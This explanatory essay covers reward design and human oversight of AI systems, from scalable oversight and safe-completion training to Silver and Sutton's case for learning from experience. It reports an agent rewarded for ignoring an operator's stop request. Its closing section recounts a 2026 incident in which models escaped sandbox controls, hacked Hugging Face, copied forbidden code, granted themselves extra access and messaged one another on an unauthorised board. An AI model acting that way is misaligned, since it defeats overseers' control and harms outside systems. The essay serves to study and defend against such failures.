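Few logs include many cases in which an operator tries to stop an agent, and an ordinary reward credits the wrong behaviour in those cases. Suppose an agent scores 1 for each finished task and 0 for each unfinished one. In five tasks out of 100, its operator tries to stop it because it is about to damage something. An agent that finishes all the other tasks scores 95 if it stops in those five and 100 if it ignores the operator and finishes them too. Training on this reward therefore favours ignoring the operator unless someone adds a penalty for it. Even when the operator sees the agent stop, they can't judge whether it would stop when nobody was watching.

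### One warning in ten million answers

Even when users can recognise a dangerous answer, the developer may hear about very few of them. In this invented example, a chatbot gives 10 million answers, of which one in 100,000 is dangerously wrong. Users report 1% of the dangerous ones, and they mark 0.1% of all answers with approval. The developer receives

10,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.01 = 1 warning

and

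10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000 marks of approval.

If each of the 100 dangerous answers has an independent 1% chance of being reported, there will be one report on average, but the chance of no reports is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Suppose a log contains 10,000 marks of approval and one warning, and the developer counts each approval as +1 and each warning as −1. A warmer tone that wins 2% more approval but doubles the number of dangerous answers would add 200 points and lose one, so it would look like a success. In a log 100 times larger, the same change would add 20,000 points and lose 100, so it would still look like a success.

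The developer could give each report a weight of 100, because only one dangerous answer in 100 leads to a report. The warmer tone would then gain 200 and lose 100, so it would still score higher. A heavier weight reflecting how bad the harm was would reverse the result, but the log doesn't contain that weight, so someone has to choose it.

Weighting also assumes that users are equally likely to report every kind of dangerous answer. If they notice advice that would obviously start a fire but never a wrong dose that looks plausible, even a heavily weighted total of their reports contains no information about wrong doses.

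### The case for asking people to judge

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, were working on a related problem before chatbots became common. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Amodei and colleagues defined scalable oversight in 2016 as the problem of using limited human oversight effectively in training.

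"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of a robot that cleans an office. Its developer wants to know how happy the office's user would be after inspecting the result for hours, but nobody can spend hours inspecting every training attempt. A signal that is easier to collect, such as whether any dirt is visible, fails if the robot hides the mess under a rug. One proposal in the paper is to collect a few careful judgements and have the robot learn which easy signals predict them, and under what conditions. Clicks and likes are also easy to collect, but a log of them usually has no careful judgements to compare them with.

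Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found a practical way to collect judgements for training. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a computer-controlled game player, and asked which clip was better. A reward model learned to predict the choices, and the agent trained on its scores while people compared clips of the agent's latest behaviour. If the predicted rewards in the two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the probability that a person prefers the first clip is

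exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

With R₁ = 2 and R₂ = 1, this is 73%. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers it to about 71%.

People gave feedback on fewer than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. They needed about an hour to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which they could recognise but might not have been able to demonstrate. Collecting comparisons throughout training kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

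The contractors typically took three to five seconds per pair, which is long enough to recognise a backflip but not to check medical advice. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes fast judgements, which take about 30 seconds or less, from slow ones, which may require research, careful reasoning and discussion. Clicks and likes mostly record fast judgements. A video lecture may seem useful at first glance even if five hours of fact-checking would show that it is full of errors. Checking a million lectures this way would take five million hours, or about 2,500 people working for a year.

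Evans and colleagues proposed collecting many fast judgements and a few slow ones, then training a model to predict the slow ones. To test the idea, they gathered about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people. Some judgements were rough estimates, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, and others were about whether a politician's statement was true. For the political statements, people had 30 seconds to give a first answer, another 90 seconds to revise it, and then six more minutes. They could use a search engine throughout.

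Slow answers were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than the researchers had expected, and differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise. The project explains clearly why quick reactions can mislead, but its data were a poor test of whether a model can correct for them.

Careful judges may also know less than the system they are judging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. They tested people on questions that specialists could answer but other people and the AI systems of the time could not. Participants who consulted an unreliable chatbot did substantially better than the chatbot alone or unaided participants.

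This result was encouraging for a very simple method, and researchers have since proposed more elaborate ones. However, *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. It also found no research on extending human oversight to the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research would produce.

### Expert preferences, written rules and adversarial prompts

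Developers mostly rely on simpler kinds of explicit supervision. A company can pay specialists to compare answers, so that a toxicologist, rather than the requester, judges a refusal to discuss poison. The toxicologist can also spot a wrong dose before any patient takes it, so developers don't need a record of the harm it would cause. However, expert time is expensive, and experts can only compare the answers they are shown.

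Written rules let a developer apply one careful decision to many cases. *PolicyAlign* (2026) points out that developers often have a safety policy, such as a usage guideline or a regulation, before they have any example answers. Its method shows the policy to a teacher model and trains a student model to behave like the teacher without seeing the policy.

*Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) describes other ways to use written policies. A model can criticise and revise its own answers according to a set of principles called a constitution, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly with a reward model that penalised rule violations. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) calls the constitutional method a partial substitute for continuous human judgement, because an AI system supplies the feedback.

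A bad rule can do damage on every prompt it covers. But people can read a rule, disagree about it and change one line, which is much harder to do with a preference spread across a million likes.

Developers also write adversarial prompts, which are requests designed to draw out an unsafe answer. These prompts make dangerous situations common enough to learn from. At the reporting rate in the earlier example, a developer would need 500 million ordinary answers to get 50 warnings. If testers write 1,000 adversarial prompts and the chatbot fails on 5% of them, they have 50 failures to study and correct. The prompts cover only the dangers that somebody thought of, so developers have to keep adding new prompts.

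### Safe-completion training

OpenAI combined written rules with reinforcement learning to train GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that earlier training taught models either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. This made the models inconsistent on dual-use requests, which ask for information that has both legitimate and harmful uses. For example, OpenAI's o3 model gave detailed instructions in reply to one question about igniting fireworks material but refused another that asked for the same information. The new method evaluates the answer instead of the user's apparent intent.

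People first write a safety specification for each category of request, such as illicit activity or privacy. For illicit activity, the test is whether the answer would make harm materially easier. The model may give a broad overview of how thieves steal cars, but not detailed guidance. If the user states a clear intention to harm someone, the model should refuse to give even general information.

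In the next stage, supervised training, OpenAI adds the specification to a prompt with an instruction to consult it, and a reasoning model writes out its reasoning and an answer. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) includes an example template for such an instruction, in which the model is told to cite the relevant parts of the policy and to treat the policy as its own memory, not as something the user wrote.

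A second model, which also has the specification, filters out unsafe answers. OpenAI then removes the specification from the prompt and trains the new model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the user's request alone. The new model learns to answer directly, to give only safe general guidance, or to refuse and suggest an alternative.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes new answers and two reward models score them. One gives a safety score s between 0 and 1, based on the specification. The other gives a helpfulness score h between 0 and 1. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives. The final reward is

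r = h × s.

The table uses invented scores and compares this reward with a weighted sum.

| Answer to a risky request | h | s | h × s | 0.7h + 0.3s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Slightly too much detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Bare refusal | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| General guidance and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

With the weighted sum, dangerous instructions get a higher reward than a bare refusal because their helpfulness outweighs the harm. Multiplying the scores prevents this, since a safety score s of zero makes the whole reward zero. But the answer with slightly too much detail still gets a higher reward than the bare refusal, so the method works as intended only if training finds the answer that is both safe and useful.

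No user's reaction enters this reward, so a refusal can earn a good score even if the person who receives it is furious.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 anonymised, safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each prompt. They compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5. A reasoning model labelled each answer safe or unsafe and rated its helpfulness from 1 to 4. Human reviewers also took part in the evaluation.

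In the controlled comparison, the new method made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety on malicious and harmless prompts about the same. In both comparisons, the remaining mistakes were less severe and the models were substantially more helpful. The controlled comparison is better evidence about the method, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways.

OpenAI ran these tests on its own models, and the automated grader applied the same kind of written policy that guided the training. If the policy permits something dangerous, a dangerous answer can score well in both training and testing. The results show that a company can train a model to follow its rules more helpfully, but someone else has to check whether the rules are right.

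### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

Many reinforcement learning researchers would object to relying so heavily on human judgement. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that it limits what AI systems can achieve. When an expert rates advice before anyone follows it, the reward depends on what the expert expects to happen. An agent trained on such ratings can't discover a better strategy that experts undervalue.

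"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes grounded rewards, which come from the environment. A health assistant could learn from a person's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor from exam results. People can supply grounded rewards too. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it tasted good, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's mathematics system, shows how well this can work. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof-checking program. All four conditions hold because the system tries its own proofs and the program can reliably check and record whether each one is valid.

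The argument also applies outside mathematics. The biased health algorithm learned from spending data, and measurements of patients' health exposed the error. For the person with the mole, a laboratory result would be a better label than their relief or a rater's opinion of the chatbot's answer. Explicit judgements often substitute for outcomes that nobody has measured, and companies could measure more of these outcomes.

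Silver and Sutton also expect experience to help with safety. They propose using a neural network to turn measurements into a reward that suits the user's goal, and adjusting the network with the user's feedback. An agent helping someone get fit might first base the reward on heart rate, sleep and step counts, then change how it combines them if the user is dissatisfied. They suggest that signs of human concern could similarly correct an agent that had begun to pursue a harmful goal, before it did great damage. They also point out that real-world trials take time, which might slow AI systems' self-improvement.

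Perfect alignment is not guaranteed. Agents that act on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and systems that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to understand.

The proposed correction works best when harm is visible, gradual and reversible. If a fitness plan leaves someone exhausted, they will probably complain in time to change it. But someone poisoned by a user may never have used the chatbot, and someone who takes a fatal dose can't send feedback. Flattery can also raise the reward if user satisfaction outranks the other signals. For mistakes that feedback would miss or report too late, a developer needs a judgement before the agent acts, even if that judgement is sometimes worse than later evidence would be.

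### Logs as tests and incident records

Even when a log can't be used to teach a model a safe response, it can still supply a situation for testing one. Yuan and colleagues kept the situation x from real ChatGPT conversations, had new models produce the action a, and used a written policy in place of the recorded consequence r.

Records can also help developers find out what went wrong after an incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped controls meant to isolate them from the internet during internal cybersecurity tests. The models then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible, and the tests ran with reduced safeguards.

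OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how investigators reviewed millions of records of the models' past attempts at training and evaluation tasks, including their written reasoning. They found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one task, an agent was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a positive reward, which reinforced the behaviour. In another task, an agent gave itself extra access rights to make a change that its tools did not allow, and training rewarded that too.

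The reward depended on the result and not on how the agent had obtained it, so it credited the wrong action. The agent's written reasoning often showed how it had obtained the result. When investigators searched this reasoning, they found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Attempts to probe systems outside the task also became more common during one of those runs. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as frequent, but the more serious kind, such as those sharing prohibited data, rose sharply.

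The records also pointed to a fault in the test. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks (22%), and some of these may have been impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. Agents that worked longer on a task were also more likely to go outside its limits. A table of test scores would have shown these attempts only as failures.

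OpenAI's report describes changes to several stages of training. In pretraining, the company is adding more material on destructive actions, unauthorised access and harm to third parties. It is also covering appropriate limits on behaviour in a wider range of situations, and improving its filters for machine-written data that could teach bad behaviour.

OpenAI is using reward models to penalise unsafe conduct in more of its reinforcement learning tasks, so that models aren't rewarded only for completing the task. It is also training models to be more honest about their actions, uncertainty and possible failures, and adding training data on actions that could harm outsiders and on interactions between agents. The company is setting thresholds for intervening when a training run produces misaligned behaviour. The report doesn't include test results for models trained with these changes.

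OpenAI also used the incident to build a new test of how often a model compromises computer systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. The drop is evidence about those safeguards, not about whether new training has changed the model.

OpenAI is expanding automated monitoring of its models' reasoning to catch similar behaviour sooner. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. But better records alone would not have been enough. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.
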